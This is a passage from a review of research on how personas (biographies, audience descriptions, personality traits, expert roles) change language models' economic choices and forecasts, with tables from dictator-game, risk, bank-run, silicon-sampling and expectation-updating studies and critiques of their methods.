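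No two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so a business estimate as high as HK$92,562 means only that club access outweighed any price difference in the experiment. The estimate is also a ratio, so it can rise because the model puts more weight on club access or because it puts less on price. If having the company pay had only reduced the weight on price, every feature's value would have risen by the same factor. For GPT-4o, the value of flexible cancellation rose by a factor of 1.5 and that of club access by a factor of 9.4, so the description also changed the weights of the features relative to one another.

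Reusens and colleagues call the two descriptions personas, but they are audience descriptions, because the model remains an assistant that decides on behalf of the student or business traveller. An assistant might be careful with a student's money, while a model playing the student might decide that one night with a harbour view was worth the price. The study is therefore good evidence about how a booking assistant would spend a customer's money, but much weaker evidence about how a rich or poor persona would spend its own. Like the slot-machine prompts, the descriptions also combine circumstances with a goal, either comfort or thrift.

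### Inferring an attitude to risk from a biography

*Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) gave two small open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, three tasks to complete using personas that stated no goal. The personas were 400 short biographies written by another model, divided evenly between men and women and among four age groups from 20 to 60. One describes Hassan, a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who likes hiking and day trading. The biographies do not vary wealth systematically, but they show how far a model acts on an attitude it has inferred from a description.

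In the first, the model labeled each person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Llama labeled 44% of the men and 4% of the women risk-loving, and it chose that label less often for older people. OLMo's labels followed a similar pattern. Studies of people also tend to find women and older people more cautious, so the direction of these differences was reasonable. The size of Llama's gap between men and women is harder to believe, since Llama labeled 94.5% of the women risk-averse.

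In the second task, the model took on the persona and divided $10 between a stock fund and a Treasury note, given the past returns of both. The differences were smaller than in the first task. Llama put $6.33 into stocks as a man and $5.11 as a woman, and OLMo put in $7.13 and $6.50. Both models also invested less in stocks when the past returns came from recessions.

The third task had the models choose between gambles and a series of sure amounts. Liu and colleagues used the point where a model switched to estimate how strongly each persona sought risk and how heavily it weighed losses. The differences between men and women, and between age groups, disappeared in this task. For example, the parameter for risk-taking with gains was 1.218 for Llama's male personas and 1.219 for its female personas.

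Liu and colleagues suggest that the models could not maintain a persona during a complicated decision. Another possible explanation is that the models relied on each gamble's average payoff, which the prompt stated, rather than on the persona. OLMo's estimates are close to those of a player who values a gamble only by its average payoff. Either way, a model that labels a persona risk-averse may not gamble cautiously when it plays that persona.

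### Changing one fact changes others

Liu and colleagues' comparison of men and women may also be confounded, because a model wrote the biographies and may have given men and women different jobs and hobbies. If Hassan invests boldly, the reason could be his day trading rather than his sex. An experimenter could instead use texts that differ in only one word, but Gui and Toubia (2023) found in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that even this may not be enough, because the model can assume different details that the texts don't state.

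They showed this by having GPT-4o mini play a shopper looking at one of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the normal one. When they raised the price and asked the model to fill in missing details, it gave higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for a rival brand, and a later expiry date. Changing the price had also changed what the model assumed about the shop and the shopper's history. The model's demand curve was also wrong. As the price rose, its purchases first rose and then fell, while purchases among about 1,000 human respondents fell.

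These inferences would be sensible in ordinary life, where prices carry information about shops and rival products, but they are a problem in an experiment meant to change only the price. Gui and Toubia describe the prompt as ambiguous between asking what a customer does when the price happens to be $5 and asking what the same customer would do if someone set the price to $5. Only the first answer should take into account whatever else tends to accompany the price.

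Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, put the problem into a formula that also fits personas. Let a be the fact the experimenter changes, L the rest of the description, x the traits it leaves out and Y the choice. The model's average answer is

E[Y | a, L] = Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] · P(x | a, L)

In a properly randomized experiment, the last term would be P(x | L), because changing a would not change the person's other traits. In the simulation, changing a can also change the mix of unstated traits.

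Suppose two personas differ only in being described as "poor" or "rich", and the model plays the poor one as desperate in 60% of runs and the rich one in 10%. Desperate personas bet in 80% of rounds and others in 20%, regardless of wealth. The poor persona then bets in 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% of rounds, and the rich one in 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%. The difference of 30 percentage points comes entirely from desperation, though it would look like a direct effect of wealth. The model might also play the poor persona as young or unschooled, and either trait could raise or lower its betting.

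Whether this is a mistake depends on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher comparing how poor and rich people gamble may want to include the real differences in age and schooling between the two groups, but one studying how losing money affects a given person would want to hold age and schooling fixed.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, provide direct evidence that personas have this problem. When they changed only a persona's attitude to risk, all 13 models they tested also changed unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case. Lin and colleagues suggest checking for this by asking the simulated person about things the experiment could not have changed. For instance, a researcher could ask the rich and poor gamblers their age and schooling, and different answers would mean that the gamblers differ in more than wealth.

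### Two remedies and their costs

A prompt can supply the missing details, for example by giving the rich and poor personas the same age, schooling and state of mind. This helps up to a point, but a model will use many facts in the prompt that a real shopper would ignore. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a rival soft drink, their simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. In another test, giving the model 14 demographic facts about each shopper left an average error of 22 percentage points in the share who bought. Adding a score for how freely the shopper spent money cut the error to 10 points, but with 25 facts it rose back to 20.

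The choice of facts also matters. In Lin and colleagues' survey experiment, adding general facts such as region and income at first made the simulated groups less alike for several models, while facts closely tied to the survey topic later made them more alike. Even when Ren and colleagues' prompts stated that the persona had no preference on an unrelated matter, changing the main trait moved the persona's choice on that matter by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. Stating a definite preference reduced this to less than 4% of cases, but it also changed the persona being simulated.

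Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment. Their prompt explains that the price is random, gives its range, and adds that the customer sees only one price and does not know it is random. This reduced the error in every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still very large. The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting what a customer would do, which may account for part of the gain.

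A matching prompt for the slot machine would tell the model that the player's savings were drawn at random and so reveal nothing about the player. Gui and Toubia did not test their remedy on personas, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that describing the experiment can alter the psychological process the researcher wants to simulate. A model told that poverty is an experimental condition may reason like an economist instead of a poor gambler, who does not think of it that way. The remedy is also of little use to a developer who wants the model to act as the persona rather than predict its behaviour.

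Telling a model that a detail is random may not always stop the detail from affecting its choices. Ren and colleagues had personas choose between a volatile fund and a stable one, and told the models that the brochure colours were random and that the persona had no colour preference. A risk-loving persona was 95 percentage points more likely than a cautious one to choose the volatile fund when that fund had the vivid brochure, but 70 points more likely when it had the muted one. Most of this difference came from three of the five models, and the other two showed little or none.

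## Do demographic descriptions alone change economic choices?

Kayla's biography gives her age, job, town and temperament, but no goal or budget. Cook and colleagues tested whether 60 biographies like this change how language models divide money. All the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and most were small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

### What the models offer without a persona

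When the prompt described a game between Player A and Player B and cast the model as Player A, eight of ten models offered between 44% and 54% of the pot on average. Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick almost nothing. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) cites a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel, which found that people give away about 28%. Some models offered less when the prompt addressed them as "you", as Kayla's prompt does. Mistral Small 3.2's offer fell from 51% to 29%.

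A model might offer half whatever the rules are, so Cook and colleagues also ran a "pie game", in which the second player chooses which of the two shares to take. Half is then the best offer even for a selfish player, and all eight models tested offered roughly that. Gemma 3 offered half when that maximized its own share and nothing when it didn't, as a self-interested player would.

The models' explanations suggest that some of them misread the dictator game. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, justified offering 40% by saying that offers of 40–50% "are commonly accepted". That is a good reason in the ultimatum game but not in the dictator game, where a refusal costs the dictator nothing. Gemma 3 also considered whether the offer would be accepted, although it concluded that a tiny offer would be enough. A model's explanation need not reflect what produced its answer, so this is weak evidence, but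 some of the apparent generosity may come from confusing the dictator game with the better-known ultimatum game.

### How much inequality aversion do the offers imply?

To infer preferences from the offers, Cook and colleagues used the formula

v(p) = (1 − p) − α·max(1 − 2p, 0) − β·max(2p − 1, 0)

Here p is the share offered, α is the weight on being ahead and β is the weight on being behind. Below an even split, raising the offer makes the dictator better off only if α is greater than ½. Above an even split, raising the offer costs the dictator money and puts them further behind, so it never benefits someone who dislikes being behind. The best offer under the formula is therefore either nothing or half, and a noise term, λ, accounts for any departure from it.

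The published estimates are logarithms. Phi-4's figure for α is 0.394, so α is e^0.394, or about 1.48. Phi-4's utility is then 1 − 1.48 = −0.48 for keeping the whole pot and 0.5 for an even split, compared with 1 and 0.5 for a purely selfish dictator. After the same conversion, α is between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the models and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers never varied.

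The exact sizes of these estimates are not very reliable. With a fixed pot, the dictator's share and the gap between the players always change together, so a strong dislike of inequality can produce the same pattern of offers as a weaker one with less noise. Phi-4's estimates are α = 1.48, β = 1.82 and λ = 0.31, but α = 0.99, β = 0.66 and λ = 0.16 would give every possible offer the same probability, apart from rounding. The offers do show whether α is above or below ½, because rescaling the estimates in this way can't move α across ½.

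The comparison with people also needs a correction, which makes the models look even less like people. In Fehr and Schmidt's original formula, α is the weight on having less than the other player and β is the weight on having more. Cook and colleagues swap the letters, but the human value they compare with their α is about 0.42 after conversion from its logarithm, almost exactly the average weight on having *less* (0.426) in a review by Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*. Cook and colleagues' α should be compared with the average weight on having more, which was 0.290 in that review and 0.331 in an expanded version, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022).

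A dictator with a weight of 0.3 would keep everything, yet people give away more than a quarter of the pot on average. Differences between people explain much of this gap. In Fehr and Schmidt's original calibration, 30% of people have a weight of 0, another 30% have 0.25, and 40% have 0.6. The average weight is only 0.315, but the 40% with weights above ½ split the pot evenly, so the average gift is 20% of the pot. A set of personas that reproduced human behaviour would have to include many who keep everything as well as many who share.

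### Sixty invented Americans

The biographies came from Nemotron-Personas, a dataset of fictional Americans that NVIDIA released in June 2025. A statistical model drew each person's age, education, occupation and home from distributions based on census data, and language models then wrote the biography. Cook and colleagues sampled 60 of these people and varied the wording and position of the instruction to think like them. They collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models.

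They then fitted a regression with persona fixed effects, which gives each persona its own average offer. The R² of this regression is the share of the variation in offers that these averages explain. It would be 0 if every persona had the same average offer and 1 if each persona's own offer never varied. The table's middle column shows the estimated offer when the prompt addresses the model as "you" and gives it no persona.

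| Model | Offer without a persona | R² with persona fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0.648 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29% | 0.056 |
| Phi-4 | 54% | 0.037 |
| OLMo 2 | 51% | 0.036 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 49% | 0.025 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 34% | 0.011 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 36% | 0.009 |

Knowing the persona therefore helps a lot in predicting Gemma 3's offer, but hardly at all in predicting the other models' offers. Adjusting for the number of terms in the regression lowers the figures for the two Phi-4 reasoning models to 0.003 and 0.001, so the persona had essentially no detectable effect on their offers.

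The paper's text gives 69% for Gemma 3, while its table gives 0.648. The regression also includes the persona's position in the prompt, which affected Gemma 3's offers, so the personas alone explain somewhat less of the variation than the table suggests. They still explained between 50% and 70% of it when the position was held fixed.

R² depends on both how far the personas move a model's offers and how much its offers vary within each persona. Suppose the personas' average offers have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a model's offers vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 15 points, R² is 25 / (25 + 225) = 0.10. If that standard deviation is only 3 points, R² is 25 / (25 + 9) = 0.74, although the personas have the same effect. Part of Gemma 3's high R² may therefore reflect how consistent its answers are. The personas raised its offers above zero, but those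 offers were often still lower than the other models'.

College major, place of residence and risk profile influenced Gemma 3 the most. It was more likely to make self-interested offers when the persona had studied business, education or a technical subject. These effects are hard to attribute to single traits, because traits overlap in a sample of 60 people. In the paper's appendix, "young" and "never married" have identical coefficients for every model, which suggests that they applied to the same personas. Cook and colleagues also estimated the risk profile from the description, so it was not independent of the other traits. For example, an entrepreneur might count as more tolerant of risk than a librarian.

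In the other models, the persona mainly changed how the model explained its choice. For example, when Mistral Small 3.1 played Kathleen, an accountant with a graduate degree, it offered 45% of the pot and wrote, "As an experienced accountant, I value fairness and balance in my decisions." Cook and colleagues report that the models generally keep their preference for near-equal splits and justify it in the persona's terms. Someone who read only the explanations would conclude that the personas were working well.

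The personas also had little effect in a task without a second player. In the McCall job-search model, an unemployed worker receives a daily benefit and a series of wage offers. A worker who accepts an offer keeps that wage permanently, so a more patient worker waits for a higher one. Cook and colleagues expected the biographies to convey different levels of patience and risk tolerance, but the personas explained between 0.6% and 6.2% of the variation (1.3% for Gemma 3). The wages and benefits also varied, which leaves a smaller share for the persona to explain. Even so, a model that responds to personas in one economic task does not necessarily respond to them in another.

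### Changing the task instead of the person

Cook and colleagues had much more success with task masking, which retells a known economic game as a different situation with the same payoffs. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount of p on a holding. If the buyer accepts, the trader receives 1 − p of the holding's value. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells the holding at full price with no extra cost. A discount is therefore a gift, like an offer in the dictator game, and a trader who cares only about money should give none.

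Both Llama 4 models dropped to zero in this version, which produced self-interested answers more often than any other version across the models. In one of two milder versions, a traveller sells leftover yen to an acquaintance, and in the other, a landlord decides whether to cut a tenant's rent. The table shows the estimated share given away when the prompt did not request an explanation. Because the masked prompts ask the model for advice, the second column uses the version of the dictator game in which the model advises Player A.

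| Model | Dictator game | Selling yen | Cutting rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 39% | 22% |
| Phi-4 | 52% | 53% | 16% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 30% | 16% | 23% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 13% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Masking had strong effects, but they were hard to predict. Phi-4 still gave away half when given the yen story, and the rent story made Gemma 3 more generous. Cook and colleagues report finding these prompts through substantial trial and error.

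In another version of the yen story, the buyer is the traveller's best friend. This changed the discount by at most about two percentage points in either direction, though most people would presumably give a close friend a better deal than an acquaintance. The kind of transaction affected the models' answers much more than who the buyer was. Who was making the offer similarly made little difference.

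The models' written reasoning suggests that masking works partly by making them draw less on what they have learned about dictator and ultimatum games. If so, the generous offers reflect that learning, and a new story changes which knowledge the models use without changing any underlying preference for equality. But the stories also change what a decent person would do. Few people feel obliged to offer an institutional buyer a discount, so a model that follows ordinary norms of fairness could split a pot evenly and still refuse to lower its price.

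### An earlier result: the simulated bank run

Kazinnik, one of the economists behind these experiments, had previously reported more encouraging results with demographic personas. In *Bank Run, Interrupted* (2024, first circulated in October 2023), she gave a language model demographic characteristics and asked how it would respond to a bank run. She reported that the differences in withdrawals between demographic groups were in line with existing studies of real depositors. *What Do LLMs Want?* cites this result as a reason for trying demographic personas.

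The later journal version, also called *Bank Run, Interrupted*, focuses less on who the depositor is and more on what the bank tells them. It finds that direct, personal and strongly reassuring messages substantially reduce the intention to withdraw. The *Online Appendix for "Bank Run, Interrupted"* gives the scenario. Respondents learn of a run on another bank in their state, see a panicky social media post and are told that some of their own deposits are uninsured. They then receive one of several messages, or none, and say whether they would withdraw their money. In March 2025, Kazinnik put the same questions to 1,200 Americans. The simulated depositors were versions of Gemma, evenly spread across bands of age, income and education.

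The simulated depositors often cited their circumstances. One wanted to withdraw because they were close to retirement, and another because they were young and had little financial experience. A third had lived through ups and downs and saw no reason to panic. A model can therefore use age to justify either choice, so, as with Kathleen, a fitting explanation is no evidence that the persona determined the choice.

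Still, demographic personas might work better here than in the dictator game for several reasons. Withdrawing is a yes-or-no decision, so a small influence can change the answer of a model that is close to indifferent. There is also no equal split to serve as a default, and income fairly directly affects how much a depositor can afford to lose. However, the simulation and the dictator game used different models, so none of these explanations is established.

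### Do personality traits work better?

Personality traits relate more directly to decisions than age or job does, because they describe how someone tends to behave. Most experiments with personality-based personas use the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, varied one personality trait at a time in the prompt and asked models what guaranteed amount they considered equal in value to each of 56 gambles. They used the answers to estimate how far each model sought or avoided risk. Without a persona, most of the models valued gambles close to their average payoff. The table shows results for openness. People who are more open tend to take more risk over gains and less over losses. Each number is the correlation between the level of openness in the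 prompt and the model's attitude to risk, and a positive number means that the model changed in the same direction as people do.

| Model | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | −0.34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.33 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.51 | −0.32 |

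Only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet followed the human pattern for both gains and losses. Gemini 1.5 Flash responded about as strongly as GPT-4o but in the opposite direction, so the two would have scored about equally on a measure of responsiveness that ignored direction.

Even GPT-4o's response was limited. High openness made it less cautious about gains but never led it to prefer a gamble to receiving the gamble's average payoff for certain. The other four traits had no significant effect on its attitude to gains or losses, although studies of people link all of them to risk-taking. The prompts may also have changed more than attitudes, because they described traits with pairs of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "unintelligent", which personality researchers usually assign to openness. A model told to be unintelligent might simply misjudge what gambles are worth, like the "very bad at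 math" personas that Horton and colleagues tested.

Agreeableness has had a clearer effect on cooperation. Hedrih (2026), in *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, reports on a study by Mizuki Sakai and colleagues in which GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better in any single round by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The researchers set each Big Five trait to its minimum or maximum while holding the others fixed. Agreeableness was the main trait that increased cooperation in all three models, and the other traits had little effect. This is unsurprising because psychologists define agreeableness partly as a tendency to trust and cooperate, so telling a model to be highly agreeable is close to telling it to cooperate.

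A study of a similar game shows that even an explicit motive can have a limited effect. For *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 Portuguese personas and gave them to four small open models. Each persona played 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini, which had no persona. Players get 3 points each if both split and 1 each if both steal. If only one steals, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The personas have names, ages and jobs, but they aren't purely demographic. For example, Pedro sells cars and always thinks of his own financial gain, while Miguel refuses to take advantage of anyone.

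Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and this was the most common outcome in every group of personas. The personas that Leon and colleagues classified as prosocial or principled cooperated most consistently. The self-interested group stole more often, and the analytical group had the fewest rounds in which both players split. These differences between groups are tentative because the analytical group contained only two personas, one of whom loves risk, and each persona played only one match per model and temperature.

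A selfish player can have good reason to cooperate for most of the match, so frequent splitting doesn't prove that the selfish personas failed. If the other player splits until someone steals and then always steals, splitting throughout earns 45 points, while stealing in the first round earns at most 5 + 14 = 19. The best plan is to split for 14 rounds and steal in the last, which earns 47. Phi-4 and Ministral, a small model from Mistral, split in all 15 rounds in most of their matches. This is stronger evidence of a cooperative default, because a self-interested player who knew that the game was ending would have stolen in the last round.

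### Why a goal works better than a biography

A stated goal gives the model a way to compare the available outcomes. Even the mixed goals that Abels and colleagues used specify what should count for and against each option. With a biography, the model has to work out most of this itself. For Kayla, a 54-year-old secretary in Georgia, it has to infer from those details how generous she would be, and then what share of $510 that implies. If either inference is uncertain, the model may default to its usual answer.

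This explanation also fits the results for personality traits. Agreeableness nearly describes the cooperative choice, and it had a consistent effect. Connecting openness to risk takes an extra inference, and different models responded to it in opposite ways. Demographic facts require the most inference, and their effects were weakest in most models. The pattern is only suggestive because these studies used different models and tasks, and several other explanations could account for the weak effects of biographies.

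Demographics may be only weakly related to how people share money. Suppose a model predicts that 55% of nurses and 45% of salespeople would split a pot evenly, and that the rest would keep everything. If its answers match those predictions, nurses give 27.5% on average and salespeople 22.5%, but occupation explains only 1% of the variation. An R² near zero would then be correct, and Gemma 3's 0.648 would be far too high. Engel's meta-analysis found that demographics significantly influence giving, but a statistically significant influence can be small. Even if this explanation is right, the other models aren't realistic, because people vary widely in how much they give, while most of these models clustered around half.

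The biographies may also be too alike. One describes Kayla as a "beam of Southern charm" who brings warmth to every room and mentors younger colleagues. If the other 59 are equally flattering, the personas differ in job and home town, but little in their descriptions would lead the model to make selfish choices.

Another possibility is that training has given the models a preference for fairness too strong for a biography to overcome. Cook and colleagues point out that developers train chat models to give answers that people like, which may favour socially desirable choices over profitable ones. This could explain why offers stayed near half even when the models' stated reasons changed. It doesn't explain why Gemma 3, also a chat model, offered nothing by default. Nor does it explain the job-search results, since deciding whether to accept a wage doesn't involve being fair to anyone else.

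The models may have been too small to make the necessary inferences. Hartley and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet followed the human pattern for openness while smaller models from the same families did not. Small models can also struggle with stated goals. In the version of the dictator game where the model advises Player A, OLMo 2, Phi-4 and Mistral v0.3 recommended giving away between 44% and 53%, even though they were told that Player A wants as many points as possible. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 and Mistral Small 3.2 are similar in size, at 27 billion and 24 billion parameters, and had R² values of 0.648 and 0.056. All of these models are also well behind current ones.

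Two experiments could help separate these explanations. Giving the same 60 biographies to a much larger model would show whether the original models were too small. Combining the biographies with the currency trade would test the role of fairness, because that story removes much of the models' tendency to split evenly. If the personas then disagreed about the discount, the models' default fairness had probably been masking differences between them. If every persona still gave no discount, the biographies probably contain too little information relevant to the choice.

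## How do personas change the beliefs and expectations a model states?

Biographies barely changed how most models divided money, but the first research on stated beliefs was much more encouraging. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues wrote short backstories from the survey answers of thousands of Americans, gave them to GPT-3, and compared its answers with those of the same people. The answers matched well enough that the researchers proposed using the model in place of human respondents in the early stages of research.

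### GPT-3 as a sample of American voters

Argyle and colleagues tested for what they called algorithmic fidelity, which is how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a model mirror those in human groups. This is a demanding standard because the model has to match the differences between groups as well as the overall average. If churchgoers and non-churchgoers disagree about something, the model's versions of them have to disagree by about as much. The standard applies to groups, and Argyle and colleagues did not expect GPT-3 to reproduce a particular person's answers.

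They called their method silicon sampling. To estimate how a population votes, it uses the equation

P(V) = Σ_B P(V | B) · P(B)

where V is the vote and B is a backstory. Without a backstory, GPT-3 draws on the mix of people who wrote its training text, which isn't the mix of people who vote. Silicon sampling replaces that mix, P(B), with one from a representative survey. It does nothing about errors in P(V | B), the model's idea of how each kind of person votes.

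Each backstory in the main test listed up to ten facts about a respondent, including race, gender, age, church attendance, ideology and party. GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". The table compares GPT-3's average probability of naming the Republican with the share of respondents who reported voting Republican. The last column shows the tetrachoric correlation, which measures how well two sets of yes-or-no answers agree person by person, assuming each answer reflects a position on a continuous scale.

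| Election | GPT-3 | Survey respondents | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 0.90 |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 0.94 |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have memorized the 2020 result. But the backstories included party and ideology, and it is usually easy to guess how a conservative Republican will vote. The match was poor for independents who leaned towards neither party, especially in 2020, though Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict. The high correlations may mostly reflect GPT-3's knowledge of how partisans vote, and they don't show how much age or church attendance contributed.

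In another test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats, as people had done in an earlier survey. The experimenters hired 2,873 people to judge the lists. The judges thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They correctly guessed the real or supposed writer's party somewhat less often for GPT-3's lists (52.2%) than for the human lists (59.5%), compared with 33% by chance.

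In the hardest test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to 11 survey questions and had it predict a twelfth. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship), to measure how strongly each pair of answers was related. The values for people and for GPT-3 differed by only 0.026 on average.

They concluded that researchers could "confidently" use silicon samples to explore hypotheses about American politics before paying for a human survey; the word-list test had cost $29 to run on GPT-3. For other subjects, they said, researchers would first have to establish the model's fidelity. Later results have been mixed, according to a review of 25 studies cited in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026).

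### How households and chief executives respond to news

Economists care about both the level of an expectation and how far it moves when news arrives. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, tested whether a persona changes how far a model's expectations move. The household persona was a 35-year-old forecasting next year's growth in household income, and the other was a chief executive forecasting growth in the firm's real profit. Both prompts set the goal of making the most accurate forecast possible.

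Each persona started with an expectation of 3% growth and received two pieces of news, one about its own income or firm and the other about GDP. Each piece of news was either +5% or −5%, which made four combinations. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all now old models, answered each combination 30 times as each persona, giving 720 forecasts in total.

Wang and Liu analyzed the forecasts with a version of the Kalman filter, a standard rule for combining an old estimate with a noisy new measurement. With one piece of news, the rule is

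new estimate = old estimate + K × (news − old estimate)

K is the Kalman gain, the weight on the news. It equals P / (P + N), where P is the variance of the error in the old estimate and N is the variance of the noise in the news. If P is 2 and N is 3, the gain is 0.4. Someone who expected 3% growth and then saw a report of 5% would revise their estimate to 3 + 0.4 × (5 − 3) = 3.8%. This is the same as putting a weight of 0.6 on the old estimate and 0.4 on the news.

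The table gives the weights that Wang and Liu estimated from the forecasts.

| Model | Persona | Old expectation | Own news | National news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Household | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | Chief executive | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Household | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chief executive | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Household | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
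| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Chief executive | 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.83 |

Both personas put more weight on their own news than on national news, though the difference for DeepSeek's household is tiny. The chief executive put more weight than the household on both kinds of news. Wang and Liu interpret the greater weight on national news as a shift of attention towards the wider economy, but national news did not consistently make up a larger share of the total weight on news. Its share rose from 45% for the household to 47% for the chief executive with GPT-4o, but fell from 49% to 46% with DeepSeek.

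The figures for Gemini's chief executive persona are doubtful. Its four average forecasts imply weights of about 0.70 on its own news and 0.61 on national news, both lower than the household persona's. The paper also reports the same four averages for Qwen 2.5, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

A more basic problem is that the two personas forecast different things. Company profits usually swing more with the economy than household incomes do, so a model with no persona might also react more strongly when forecasting profits. Wang and Liu did not test a model without a persona. Having both personas forecast the same quantity, such as inflation, would have isolated the persona's effect.

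The weights also add up to more than 1, which Wang and Liu treat as a departure from rational updating. When both pieces of news were +5%, GPT-4o with the household persona forecast 7.0% on average, although a weighted average of the original 3% and the two 5% figures cannot exceed 5%. But the prompt calls each figure an "update", which could reasonably be read as a change to add to the original 3%. DeepSeek with the chief executive persona forecast exactly 8% in all 30 runs, which is 3 + 5. If the models were adding in this way, the high forecasts reflect an ambiguous prompt rather than an overreaction to news.

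### When thousands of experts agree

In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) prompted GPT-4o with 2,368 personas of economic experts and had each persona answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, from 2013 to 2025. The prompt included the bank's latest press release and recent economic figures. As a baseline, they collected 100 forecasts per round without a persona.

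The personas did not measurably improve accuracy, and their forecasts hardly differed. In the median round, the standard deviation of their forecasts for the following year's inflation was 0.041 percentage points, compared with 0.243 for the human experts. The interquartile range was zero, so at least half of the personas gave exactly the same number.

Part of this agreement comes from how Iadisernia and Camassa chose the personas. They started with Persona Hub, a public collection of about 370 million descriptions of experts, and kept only those that were neutral, focused on Europe and knowledgeable about monetary policy. This filter removed, for example, a technologist who objects to central banks manipulating markets. The remaining experts had few stated reasons to disagree, and they all received the same data. GPT-4o may also have memorized actual inflation figures for the rounds before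 2024, which would further reduce the influence of a persona.

Other experiments with economic forecasts have found larger effects. Iadisernia and Camassa cite work by Hansen and colleagues on the American version of the survey, in which removing detailed descriptions of the forecasters made the forecasts less accurate. They also cite a study by Zarifhonarvar in which personas with different political views expected different inflation, much as real partisans do. Unlike a neutral expert's job description, a persona's politics suggests which way its forecast should lean.

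### Does telling a model to be rational reduce its biases?

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested how personas affect both preferences and beliefs. They gave 12 models 16 questions that psychologists had used to demonstrate human biases. Six questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, and ten concerned beliefs, such as whether a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. The researchers asked each model each question 100 times and classified the answers as rational, human-like or neither.

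One preference question illustrates the scoring. In the first scenario, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of winning another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both scenarios offer a choice between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first scenario and gamble in the second, so they treat identical outcomes differently depending on whether they look like gains or losses.

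Without a persona, the large models often gave human-like answers to questions about preferences but mostly rational answers to questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions and mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions. Newer and larger models were less rational on preferences and more rational on beliefs than older and smaller ones.

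Bini and colleagues then added a one-sentence persona, either a "rational investor" who uses expected utility or a "real-world retail investor". Expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. The table shows the change in the share of rational answers, averaged over all 12 models.

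| Persona | Preference questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rational investor | +4.3 points | +3.3 points |
| Retail investor | −3.9 points | −0.2 points |

The rational persona helped slightly with both kinds of question, though its effect on beliefs was significant only at the 10% level. The retail investor persona had a significant effect on preferences (−3.9 percentage points) but not on beliefs (−0.2). This is weak evidence that beliefs are harder to move, because each estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points and the difference between them could easily be chance.

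The scoring may slightly understate how well the models followed the rational persona. On the question about $1,000 and $2,000, Bini and colleagues counted an answer as rational only if the model took the certain amount in both scenarios. Gambling in both is also consistent with expected utility for someone who likes risk, but they classified it as neither rational nor human-like, even though the persona never specified an attitude to risk.

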